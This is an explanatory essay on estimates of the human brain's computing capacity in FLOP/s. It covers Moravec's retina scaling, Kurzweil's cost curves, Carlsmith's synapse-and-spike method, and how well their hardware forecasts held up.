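# The human brain's computing capacity as a threshold for machine intelligence

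## What is being compared, and the steps from computation to control

Estimates of the human brain's computing capacity express what a brain does in arithmetic operations per second, the unit engineers use for computers. An early estimate, by the mathematician John von Neumann, appeared in 1958, the year after his death. Later forecasters, including the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, compared such estimates with the rising power of computers to predict the year computers would catch up. A longer version of the argument goes from machines with the brain's computing power to machines with more than human intelligence, and then to machines with more power over the world than humans have.

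*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) surveys the estimates. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. He consulted more than 30 experts and warns that his numbers "should be held lightly".

### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell that specialises in sending and receiving signals. Branches called dendrites collect input from other neurons, and a long fibre, the axon, carries output away. At rest, the inside of the cell is at about −70 millivolts relative to the outside. Input pushes this voltage up or down. If it reaches about −55 millivolts, channels in the cell's membrane open and charged atoms flow in, causing a jump in voltage, called a spike, that lasts about a millisecond.

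The spike travels down the axon to its many endings, each of which meets another cell at a synapse. There the spike can trigger the release of chemicals that cross a narrow gap and slightly change the voltage of the receiving neuron. Neuroscientists often summarise the expected size of this change as a single number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with the two cells' past activity, which is one way a brain learns. Neurons also signal in other ways, such as through chemicals that drift among many cells, and experts disagree about how much computation these add.

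The usual figure for the number of neurons in the human brain, 86 billion, comes from a 2009 study of only four male brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, reworked the statistics and found that, with so few brains, the true average could be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. The only other study he could find used the same technique on the brains of five elderly women and averaged 67 billion, with a range for the true average of 61 to 73 billion. Nobody has a good explanation for the difference between the two studies. This uncertainty hardly matters for comparisons with computers, because the highest and lowest of these figures differ by a factor of 1.6, while estimates of the brain's computation differ by factors of a thousand or more. A 2024 review, *The uniqueness of the human brain*, puts only about 16 billion of the 86 billion neurons in the cerebral cortex, the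 folded outer layer that people usually associate with reasoning.

Synapses are harder to count because they are only a few hundred nanometres across, so counting them takes an electron microscope, and because they begin to decay soon after death. Most estimates Carlsmith found range from 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, or 10^14 to 10^15 in the whole brain. The brain runs on about 20 watts. Carlsmith found figures from 10 to 20 watts, and *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* (2019) gives 15 to 25.

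### FLOP and FLOP/s

A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation, with significant digits multiplied by a base raised to a power. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs per second. The estimates require only that some number of FLOP/s would be enough to do what neurons do, even if neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic.

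FLOP is a total and FLOP/s is a rate, and confusing them can make a comparison wrong by many orders of magnitude. By the figures Carlsmith cites, the image-recognition program ResNet-152 needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify one image, and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, which means adjusting the program on example images until it worked. A computer that uses it to classify ten images a second must therefore supply 10^11 FLOP/s, which is the running compute. At that rate, the same computer would need 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years, to perform the 10^19 FLOP of training compute, so a computer fast enough to run a system can be too slow to train it in a practical time.

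A machine's FLOP/s figure also depends on the precision of its arithmetic. A computer stores each number in a fixed count of bits. Sixty-four bits hold about sixteen significant decimal digits, 32 bits about seven, and 16 bits about three. Arithmetic on shorter numbers needs far fewer transistors. Carlsmith cites one count of roughly 3,000 transistors for a circuit that multiplies 8-bit numbers, and another of more than 20,000 for a 32-bit circuit. A chip can therefore fit many more of the smaller circuits in the same area, and it can also fetch more short numbers from memory in the same time. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, for example, performs about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s in the 64-bit arithmetic that supercomputer rankings use, and about 10^18 in 32-bit arithmetic. Makers of AI chips usually advertise figures for 16 bits or fewer, which are higher still.

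Low-precision operations seem to be the right ones to compare with the brain's. One study that Carlsmith cites found that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, though other work suggests less, and he guesses that 8-bit operations would be enough. Comparing a brain estimate of this kind with a computer's 64-bit figure therefore underrates the computer.

### Three steps

The argument from computing power to power over the world has three steps.

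1. The human brain has a computing capacity, C.
2. A machine with at least C can equal or exceed human intelligence.
3. Whoever exceeds human intelligence exceeds the human capacity to control the environment.

Each of these can fail while the other two hold.

Step 1 requires a definition as well as a measurement, because Carlsmith separates four things that people may mean by the FLOP/s "equivalent" to a brain. They may mean the FLOP/s that suffice for the brain's tasks by any method, the FLOP/s that suffice by a method resembling the brain's own, the FLOP/s of a system that engineers could realistically find, or some looser analogy with the way people rate computers. These need not give the same answer. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* reports published estimates of raw capacity from 10^13 to 10^16 operations a second. A common choice within that range is 10^15 FLOP/s, which comes from counting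 the spikes that arrive at synapses each second and allowing some arithmetic for each. Carlsmith gives probabilities rather than a single value for C. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain does, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is required at under 10%. If no single C exists, machines might still overtake people at everything, but we could not use the brain's capacity to estimate when.

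Step 2 can fail even if C is exactly right, because a fast computer is useless without suitable software. Hardware parity is the point at which a computer's FLOP/s equals a chosen estimate for one human brain. Functional parity is the point at which a machine performs the tasks that people perform as well as they do, by whatever means. Carlsmith defines tasks by their inputs and outputs, so whether the machine is conscious does not matter. His examples include reading a description of a complex software problem and producing code that solves it within an hour, and reading a paper submitted to *Nature* and writing a review as good as an average referee's within a week.

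A machine with hardware parity still needs the right software to reach functional parity, and for a trained system, creating that software takes training compute and data. The machine also needs enough memory and fast enough connections to keep its arithmetic units busy. Carlsmith sets memory and connections aside by assumption and does not try to estimate how hard the software is to create. A machine with far less than C could also reach functional parity on a given task, because the brain may not do that task with the least possible computation. C describes one generic brain. Carlsmith says explicitly that his figure need not cover a "superbrain" with every skill that any person has, so his estimate bears on equalling one person, and the words "or exceed" in step 2 need a separate argument.

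Step 3 moves from intellectual ability to control over the environment, which here means the ability to bring about chosen large-scale changes in the world, including against opposition. A machine might do every intellectual task better than any person and still own nothing, have no way to act except through people, and depend on them for its electricity. Conversely, a system of modest ability could control a great deal if people handed that control over. It is also unclear whose capacity the machine is supposed to exceed, since one person can do very little to the environment on a large scale and several billion people can do a lot. Brain size does not determine this kind of control. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human average.

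### Six meanings of "surpassing the brain"

People who say that machines have surpassed the brain, or soon will, may mean any of the following.

- The fastest single computer performs more FLOP/s than one brain.
- A computer that an ordinary buyer can afford performs more FLOP/s than one brain.
- The training of one AI system takes more FLOP than a brain performs in a lifetime.
- All the world's computers together perform more FLOP/s than all the world's brains.
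- A machine performs human tasks as well as people do, or better.
- Machines have more control over the environment than people have.

Suppose that C is 10^15 FLOP/s. When Carlsmith wrote in 2020, the fastest computer, Fugaku, was about 400 times faster than that and cost about $1 billion. A V100, an Nvidia chip that sold for around $10,000, reached about a tenth of C. Whether machines had surpassed the brain by 2020 therefore depends on whether we compare it with the fastest computer or with one that a person of ordinary means could buy.

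The lifetime comparison and the comparison with all of humanity are easy to confuse because this value of C gives them similar numbers. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain at 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 10^24 FLOP by the age of thirty. Eight billion such brains together perform 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s. A computer that sustains 10^18 FLOP/s would reach the thirty-year total in under twelve days, but matching humanity's rate would take eight million such computers.

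Task performance and control have no FLOP/s figure at all. Evidence about them has to come from watching what machines do.

### Ten-digit numbers on paper

A contest run by General Electric shows how much two fair measurements of the same brain can differ. The company had six "intelligent adults" race OARAC, a computer bound for the U.S. Air Force, to multiply 8,645,392,175 by itself. The people took between four and a half and eight minutes, and all six got it wrong. Connie Hodgson of Syracuse came closest, missing by a trillion because she forgot to carry a 1. OARAC took about a thousandth of a second and got all twenty digits right. *Popular Mechanics* printed a photograph of one of the contestants in June 1953, and a blog post, *1953 OARAC Computer*, retells the story.

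Eight minutes is 480 seconds, so the slowest contestant worked at about 2 × 10^-3 multiplications a second, and the fastest at not quite twice that. (Strictly, their rate of correct multiplications was zero.) The common estimate for the brain that did this work is 10^15 FLOP/s. Divide one by the other:

10^15 ÷ (2 × 10^-3) = 5 × 10^17

The two figures differ by more than 17 orders of magnitude.

Part of the gap depends on what counts as an operation. Long multiplication of two ten-digit numbers takes about a hundred single-digit products and about as many additions. Counted that way, the contestants managed roughly one step every two seconds, and the gap shrinks to about 15 orders of magnitude. Changing the definition of an operation again won't close the rest of the gap, because the two figures measure different things. The pen-and-paper rate measures how quickly a person completes one deliberate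 procedure, using the paper as memory. The figure of 10^15 FLOP/s is a guess at the arithmetic a computer would need to replace everything the brain is doing at the time, including seeing the digits, steering the pencil, recalling the times tables and keeping the body upright.

Carlsmith makes the same point with a smaller calculation. A person who multiplies two 32-bit numbers mentally uses a lot of spikes and energy, while a computer does it in one FLOP. He adds that evolution did not shape the brain to multiply large numbers, and suggests that recognising objects, such as predators and food, is a better test of what brain tissue can do.

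At about a thousand multiplications a second, OARAC had roughly a trillionth of the brain's estimated capacity. Yet at its assigned task it was somewhere between 270,000 and 480,000 times faster than the people. Whether the computers of 1953 had already passed the brain therefore depends on which of these measures is used.

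## The view that matching the brain's hardware sets the date

Moravec based his estimate on vision, which brains do well, rather than on tasks like long multiplication, which they do badly. In the early 1970s he was working on robots as a student of John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, and was trying to make a computer judge depth from pairs of camera images. The laboratory's computer was far too slow to keep up with the images. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he concluded the work of a whole nervous system must be even further out of reach, and he tried to estimate how much computing it would take. Kurzweil later used a different method and got a higher estimate. Both men expected cheap computers to match the brain in the 2020s, and intelligent machines to follow within a decade or two.

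### One retina, a hundred thousand times over

The retina is the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it better than most of the brain, and robot-vision programs do a similar job, so Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, used it as an exchange rate between tissue and computing. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each one signals whether its own small patch of the image contains an edge or a movement, and the retina gets through about ten such images a second. A vision program, in Moravec's experience, needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. So the retina's job takes:

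1,000,000 points × 10 times a second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions a second

Engineers of the time measured computer speed in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), where an instruction is a basic step such as adding two ten-digit numbers. Matching the retina would take 1,000 MIPS. Moravec took the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated its capacity at 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

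The ratio of 100,000 is rough. Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which would allow a ratio as low as 30,000. In his 2008 Scientific American article *Rise of the Robots*, he counted only the tenth of a millimetre that holds the image-processing circuits. That layer weighs 0.02 grams, the brain weighs 75,000 times as much, and rounding up gives 100 million MIPS again.

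This method doesn't require anyone to know what a synapse or a neuron computes. When a reader complained that Moravec had ignored the fine structure inside neurons, he replied that he had started from the whole retina. His total already includes whatever happens inside its cells, unless the retina produces results that nobody yet suspects.

His figure had changed a good deal by then.

| When | Basis of the estimate | Operations a second | Machine he had in mind |
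|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Switching operations in the brain, compared with computer circuits | 10^12 | A million linked chips, after ten years and a few billion dollars |
| Mid-1980s | The retina, scaled up by number of neurons | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | The retina, scaled up by volume | 10^14 | A $1,000 personal computer by about 2030 |

Between the last two estimates, Moravec's requirement rose tenfold and his target price fell tenfold, but the date hardly changed because computing was getting cheaper faster than he had assumed. He plotted the computing power that $1,000 bought from 1900 to 1997. It had doubled every two years after World War II, every 18 months in the 1980s, and about every year by the late 1990s. If that trend continued, home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

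By 2008 he was less confident about the pace. A typical home computer then had about a ten-thousandth of the required power, and he thought it would take another 20 or 30 years to close the gap, which would be between 2028 and 2038. A factor of 10,000 is a little over thirteen doublings, so he was now allowing at least eighteen months for each. His date for robots that begin to rival human intelligence stayed at 2050. Moravec's *Rise of the Robots* (1999), the first version of the same article, already had that date under its title.

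The predicted date depends on the $1,000 threshold as much as on the brain estimate. Supercomputers in 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's figure, but he thought nobody would use a $20 million machine to do what any person can do. Grace (2015), writing for the forecasting project AI Impacts, found this reasoning hard to follow. A $1,000 "brain" that works 40 hours a week for a few years costs about 16 cents an hour, far less than a human worker. She estimated that a machine able to replace someone paid $50 an hour would be worth building at about $1 million, and computers that match the brain should reach that price a little over a decade before they reach $1,000.

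### Kurzweil's curve

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, estimated the brain's capacity by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations a second for each connection. The result is 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, which is 200 times Moravec's estimate. Kurzweil had used the same figure in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

For the date he plotted the speed that $1,000 buys, using 49 machines from across the twentieth century. On a scale where steady exponential growth makes a straight line, his points curved upward. He fitted this formula to them:

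calculations a second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) ÷ 100) − 11)

For 2023 the exponent is almost exactly 16, so $1,000 should buy about 10^16 calculations a second. Kurzweil therefore wrote that $1,000 would buy one brain "around the year 2023", though elsewhere in the essay he wrote "around 2020". For the part of the curve from 2000 onwards, he counted simplified neural-network calculations, which he assumed were at least 100 times cheaper than those of an ordinary processor.

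In 2005 Kurzweil lowered the estimate to 10^16 for a simulation that reproduces what each brain region does, and put a detailed simulation of every neuron and connection at about 10^19. Both figures are in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. The date for $1,000 stayed at 2023, because he projected such rapid growth in computing that a factor of two changes the date by less than a year. Even 10^19 would arrive by about 2031. Kurzweil himself made the general point that large differences in the brain estimate move the date by only a few years. This is the best answer to the objection that the estimates are too uncertain to use, but it holds only while computing keeps getting cheaper at that speed.

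Kurzweil did not expect machine intelligence to arrive at the same time as the hardware. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* records his prediction that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a computer tries to convince a human judge that it is human. His better-known date, 2045 for what he calls the Singularity, is also based on hardware. He projected that by the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy as much computation as all living human brains perform. He kept both dates in *The Singularity is Nearer* in 2024.

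### Why they expected software to follow

Moravec's evidence came from watching robots improve. A vision program could track a white line at 1 MIPS, a patch of grey at 10 MIPS, and an ordinary road at 100 MIPS. Programs that could find an object in a cluttered bin already existed, but they took about an hour at 10 MIPS, so the obstacle there was speed.

Moravec also blamed AI's poor record on a lack of computing power, which meant that AI had hardly been tried. General computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) attributes this to money. Researchers went from ten-million-dollar machines in the mid-1960s to ten-thousand-dollar workstations in the late 1980s, so the money behind each program shrank as fast as computers improved. After 1990 the power available to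 them doubled every year. Machines then began to read print and recognise speech, and a program running on a 50-MIPS computer proved a conjecture that had defeated mathematicians for sixty years.

More computing power also changed how programs were made. People wrote the best 1-MIPS programs by hand, but larger programs had too many settings to adjust by hand and learned most of them from examples. A factory could do the learning once on a big computer and copy the result into every robot. Moravec also argued from evolution. It had produced human intelligence through small, useful steps and, he guessed, no more than 10^18 survival experiments. He thought engineers could follow a similar path and sometimes find solutions in biology.

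Kurzweil relied more on copying the brain. He called brain-level hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and expected the software to come from scanning brains in ever finer detail, eventually with robots the size of blood cells. He argued that scanning was improving exponentially too. The neuroscientist David Linden objected that Kurzweil was confusing collecting data about the brain with gaining insight into it, and that insight grows much more slowly.

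### McCarthy's objection and Hanson's questions

McCarthy disagreed with his former student Moravec that slow hardware was holding AI back. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) gives his opinion that the computers of 30 years earlier, the 1-MIPS machines Moravec blamed for the stall, were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". When people beat computers at a task, or a computer needed enormous amounts of computation to keep up, McCarthy took this as a sign that programmers did not yet understand the task. He added that most AI researchers thought new fundamental ideas were necessary, so nobody could predict when machines would reach human-level intelligence. If he is right, knowing when computers will match the brain's hardware does not tell us when they will match its abilities.

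Missing ideas would also have produced the thirty-year stall, so the stall doesn't settle the matter. To test Moravec's view, the economist Robin Hanson asked in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) why, if progress depends on how powerful each researcher's computer is, we shouldn't dismiss nearly all the researchers and give supercomputers to the few who remain. Moravec answered that giving all the equipment to 1% of the sites would gain about seven years, but that the political fallout would probably cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that, by Moravec's logic, the change would be worthwhile even with that cut.

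Moravec then conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in an extreme case, but wrote that under the conditions of the time computer power was "the pacing factor for AI". A few days later he sent a small model in which a thousand researchers start with 100 MIPS each, computing power per dollar doubles every year, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. They get there in year 20. If their employers keep only ten of them and spend the savings on computers, the hardware is ready in year 14. Moravec doubted that the ten researchers would be ready by then, because much of research is trial and error and ten people get too few tries. The model therefore requires enough attempts by enough people as well as enough computing power, but it gives a date only for the computing power. Hanson replied that the model was incomplete until someone said how many attempts were necessary and what each would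 cost.

Moravec never adequately answered another of Hanson's objections. Progress in chess, vision, speech and handwriting had tracked computer speed, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields precisely because they looked limited by speed. They worked instead on problems that seemed limited by how much a program knew, and examples from vision can't show that faster machines would help with those. Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs terabytes of knowledge as well as trillions of operations a second. When Hanson asked whether faster computers would supply the terabytes, Moravec agreed that bigger systems would need much more data-gathering, and hoped a commercial robot industry would pay for it. He had good evidence that too little computing power holds a field back, but much less evidence that having enough produces progress.

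### Whether the retina can stand for the cortex

Moravec's figure for the whole brain comes from multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by 100,000. Anders Sandberg, who later co-wrote a study of brain emulation, questioned this step in the same commentary. The retina is flat, regular and highly specialised, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may do more computing in the same space. He also thought it wrong to scale by volume. By his count the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which gives 10^6 to 10^7 MIPS. Sandberg wrote that this made Moravec's figure too small, but by his numbers it is too large. With the modern count of 86 billion neurons, the estimate is just below 10^6 MIPS, about a hundredth of Moravec's.

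Sandberg then estimated the cortex's computing capacity directly. He grouped its neurons into columns of about 100, estimated 10^14 links between columns, and assumed 100 spikes a second on each link and one instruction per spike. That comes to 10^10 MIPS, 100 times Moravec's figure.

Moravec defended using volume by arguing that evolution can build two small neurons or one large one with the same resources, so it should get the most computation out of each cubic millimetre, however many cells that takes. He dismissed counts of spikes because only the final computation matters, "not the fuss in doing it". But he admitted that the retina is atypical and that he couldn't tell which way this biased the result. Evolution may have packed the retina unusually tightly because vision is so important and the retina has to be so thin, which would make his figure of 10^14 too high. Or the need to be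 transparent may have limited how much the retina could compute, which would make the figure too low.

Moravec could have tested the scaling on a second part of the brain with a known function and a matching program, and he said he would have used one if he had found it. Without that test, the 10^14 estimate needs a margin of error of at least a factor of 100 in each direction. That range, 10^12 to 10^16, includes Kurzweil's 2005 figure and the 10^15 that Carlsmith later thought more likely than not to be enough.

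### Whether Deep Blue confirms the estimate

Moravec considered computer chess an independent check on his retina calculation. In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a close match. Deep Blue's special-purpose chips examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary chess program spent about 16,000 instructions on each position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS at chess, a thirtieth of the 100 million MIPS Moravec had estimated for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, in which case the retina calculation would lead us to expect a close match.

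Nobody has measured Kasparov's efficiency, though. If the true figure for the brain were Sandberg's 10^10 MIPS, Deep Blue would have had about one three-thousandth of it, and that would have sounded plausible too. Moravec put human general-purpose calculation at under a millionth of a MIPS, less than 10^-14 of his total for the brain. If a task can use such a small share of the brain's power, a thirtieth for chess is only a guess. The match could have counted against Moravec's estimate only if Deep Blue had needed far more than 100 million MIPS to win.

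McCarthy also complained that chess programs were "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding", and argued, correctly, that better programs would need far less. In 2009 the chess program Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires at grandmaster level. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, which is about 320 MIPS at Moravec's rate of 16,000 instructions a position. The figure of 3 million MIPS therefore reflects Deep Blue's way of playing chess, and the check supports very little beyond chess.

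### Grading the hardware forecast

It is easier to check whether the hardware arrived on time. Graphics cards are the obvious hardware to check, because they do the same arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once and are among the cheapest ways for an ordinary buyer to get FLOP/s. Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 3080 in September 2020 at $699, with a peak of about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. The RTX 4080 Super followed in January 2024 at $999, with peaks of about 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic and 4 × 10^14 in 8-bit.

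Moravec counted instructions, which are not quite the same as FLOP. Grace converted his 100 million MIPS to 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, using a conversion that Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom fitted to real computers. The cheaper card reached that speed in 2020. If we instead count one instruction as one FLOP, the $999 card reaches about half the target in 32-bit arithmetic and four times the target in 8-bit. Moravec's prediction of the 2020s was right about speed, and his more pessimistic forecast from 2008 was too cautious.

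Two things count against him. First, his MIPS figures came from benchmarks meant to represent ordinary programs, while a graphics card reaches its peak only on work that splits into many identical pieces. He had met this problem himself in 1992, when he spent a sabbatical trying to fit a robot program onto a parallel computer with 4,096 processors and never got more than about 40 MIPS from it, compared with 20 from his desktop workstation. The card is still a fair choice for his own reference task, because detecting edges at a million points does split up this way. Second, the card has too little memory. Allowing a byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, he estimated that a humanlike machine would need 100 million megabytes, and the $999 card has about 16,000.

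Kurzweil did worse. He expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations a second around 2023, and his earlier estimate was twice that. The $999 card of January 2024 falls short of 10^16 by a factor of nearly 200 in 32-bit arithmetic and about 24 in 8-bit arithmetic. The 8-bit comparison is fairer because he was counting simple neural-network calculations. He was closer on supercomputers, which he expected to reach 2 × 10^16 by 2010. They reached it in 2013.

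The main error in his forecast was the growth rate. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation, and presents this as evidence that the trend is on schedule. But his 2005 formula gives a gain of well over 100,000 times for the same period. Consumer cards have lately improved even more slowly. The RTX 5080 of January 2025, also $999, has a 32-bit peak of about 5.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s, so speed per dollar at list price rose by about a third in a little over four years, while his formula gives a more than twentyfold rise. A 24-fold shortfall would delay his date by less than five years at one doubling a year, but would take decades to make up at the pace of these cards.

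## The view that the brain shows how much computation is enough

Moravec and Kurzweil wanted to predict when machine intelligence would arrive. Carlsmith wanted to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to do anything a human brain does, given the right software. Open Philanthropy needed such a number for a separate study of what it would take to train AI systems. The work grew out of arguments made by Dario Amodei, who was one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers and now runs the AI company Anthropic. Carlsmith doesn't predict a year for machine intelligence, and he doubts that the brain has a single true FLOP/s figure.

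### Counting the bricks in a bridge

Carlsmith (2020) explains the reasoning with a bridge in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, his summary of the longer work. Suppose you want to build a brick bridge across the local river and wonder whether you have enough bricks. If the river already has a brick bridge, you can count its bricks. If there are 100,000, you know that 100,000 are enough. You don't know that you need that many, because a better engineer might manage with 20,000.

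Because the brain can perform the full range of human tasks, studying it can show that a given amount of computation is enough for them. It is much harder to show that this amount is required, because we would have to rule out every method that uses less, including those nobody has thought of yet. The brain's capacity can far exceed what a single task requires. The usual estimate puts the brain of each of General Electric's contestants at 10^15 FLOP/s, while the multiplication they got wrong takes about two hundred small steps.

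The gap may be smaller for a machine that has to do everything people do. Paul Christiano, another of Open Philanthropy's advisers, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If he is right, a machine would need nearly as much computing power as the brain to do those tasks. Carlsmith reports the suggestion but did not investigate it.

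### Why no single number is the brain's equivalent

Suppose a bridge is made of steel. We could work out how many bricks a bridge would need to carry the same traffic over the same river, but it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge "equals" until we say what the answer is for. Carlsmith thinks the same is true of asking how many FLOP/s are "equivalent" to a brain. He separates four meanings of the term, and each has its own problem.

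- The FLOP/s required by any method whatever have a definite minimum in principle, but one example system can't reveal it, for the same reason that the old bridge can't.
- The FLOP/s required by a method that resembles the brain's depend on how close the resemblance has to be. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 study of brain emulation has figures from 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of neurons in groups to 10^43 for one that follows single molecules. If we pick the level of detail by asking which details the tasks need, we are back to asking what the tasks require.
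- The FLOP/s of a system that engineers could realistically find depend on the engineers, their training methods and how long they search, so the number can change while the brain stays the same.
- Rating a brain as we rate computers leaves us to decide what to count. A chip's rating counts operations that its designers built it to perform, but nobody has a design document for the brain, and the decision usually leads back to the task or to the resemblance.

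Carlsmith avoids the problem by requiring only that his computing budget be big enough. It doesn't have to be unique, minimal or faithful to biology.

### Multiplying synapses by spikes

He gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the FLOP/s needed to copy the brain's cells in enough detail to reproduce its abilities. A complete physical simulation would cost vastly more than anyone could supply. The method avoids this by noting that whatever happens inside a neuron can affect what the brain does only if it changes the signals that the neuron sends to other cells. A program that gets those signals right can ignore the rest of the cell's chemistry. The main calculation is:

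FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes arriving at each synapse per second × FLOP per spike

| Factor | Low | High | Where the range comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 10^15 | 1,000 to 10,000 for each of about 10^11 neurons |
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 1 | Recordings of neurons, and the energy that spikes use |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 100 | One addition, or one addition plus a wide allowance for complications |
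| FLOP/s for the whole brain | 10^13 | 10^17 | The product of the three factors |

Carlsmith uses a much lower spike rate than many earlier writers. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but recordings from living animals usually show average rates between 0.01 and 10, and they probably miss many cells that rarely fire. The brain's energy use puts a tighter limit on the average. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that neurons in the cortex average about 0.16 spikes a second. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and an average of 13 would take more than the whole body uses.

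Kurzweil had assumed 200 calculations a second for each connection. In his 2005 book he based the same rate on the five milliseconds a connection takes to reset, so it is a maximum rather than an average. Using one spike a second instead lowers his total from 2 × 10^16 calculations a second to 10^14, which happens to be Moravec's figure.

The low value for FLOP per spike comes from the simplest account of a synapse, in which an arriving spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by the synaptic weight. A computer can imitate this with one addition. In a real synapse, the effect rises and fades over some milliseconds as channels in the membrane open and close. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimates that modeling this curve takes at least 40 FLOP, and Carlsmith's high value of 100 is more than enough to cover that.

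The computation needed for firing and for learning falls in the same range. Models of when a neuron fires take from about 100 to about a million FLOP/s per neuron, which again gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. Learning changes the weights, and common learning rules take only a few FLOP per change, so he allows 1 to 100 FLOP per spike for learning too. He guesses that the brain's remaining signals, such as chemicals that drift among many cells, would add little because they are slower, rarer or less precise.

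This agreement results partly from his own choices. He started from one FLOP per spike, saw that allowing 100 times as many would cover most of the complications, and says that his low and high values are "neither principled nor fully independent". On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of his ranges are about 3 × 10^14 synapses, 0.3 spikes a second and 10 FLOP per spike, which multiply to about 10^15 FLOP/s.

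These estimates assume that a synapse needs no computation while no spike is arriving. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With a thousand steps a second, that takes 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s even at one FLOP per synapse per step, so the least demanding version would need as much computation as the top of Carlsmith's range. He considers this a problem for hardware engineers rather than a fact about the brain. Ordinary AI chips do waste a lot of computation multiplying by zero, and some newer designs try to skip those operations.

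The method could also give a figure that is far too high, as he shows by applying it to a computer chip. An Nvidia V100 has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might allow one FLOP per transistor per tick and conclude that matching the chip takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10^14 FLOP/s. The estimate is 200,000 times too high because the method counts the wrong parts.

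Neurons may likewise be the wrong parts to model. In recordings from local networks of thousands of neurons, about ten variables seem enough to describe the activity. If the brain uses many unreliable neurons to represent one quantity, a computer could store that quantity once and skip most of the synapses. Carlsmith writes that he would look into this first, given more time. The chip example doesn't prove that 10^13 to 10^17 is too high, because someone who doesn't understand a machine can also leave out something essential and get too low a figure. But on the whole, Carlsmith finds the reasons for going lower more persuasive than the reasons for going higher.

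### Scaling up from machine vision

A second approach, the functional method, takes a part of the brain whose job a program can already do and scales up the program's computation to the whole brain. Moravec did this with the retina. Carlsmith's estimates from the retina range from 10^12 to 10^20 FLOP/s, depending on the program and the scaling, and he gives them little weight. He also applies the method to the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes, because artificial neural networks can now name objects in photographs about as accurately as people.

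One such network, EfficientNet-B2, takes about 10^9 FLOP to put a photograph into one of 1,000 categories. People can recognise about ten images a second, and at that pace the network needs 10^10 FLOP/s. The visual cortex has somewhere between 1% and 10% of the brain's neurons. If the network did everything that the visual cortex does, the whole brain would come to:

10^10 ÷ 10% = 10^11 FLOP/s, up to 10^10 ÷ 1% = 10^12 FLOP/s

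Both results are below the low end of the range estimated by counting synapses. But the network does much less than the visual cortex, which also takes part in movement, prediction and learning. The network is also worse than a person in some ways at naming pictures. Small changes to an image can make it give the wrong name, it works with smaller images than the eye supplies, and it sorts them into 1,000 categories, while the number a person can recognize is unknown.

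The estimate therefore also depends on what share of the visual cortex's work the network replaces and how much bigger the network would have to be to do that share as well as people do. If it replaces 1% of the work and would have to be ten times bigger, the estimate for the whole brain is 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s. Nobody has measured either quantity, and different guesses could give almost any answer.

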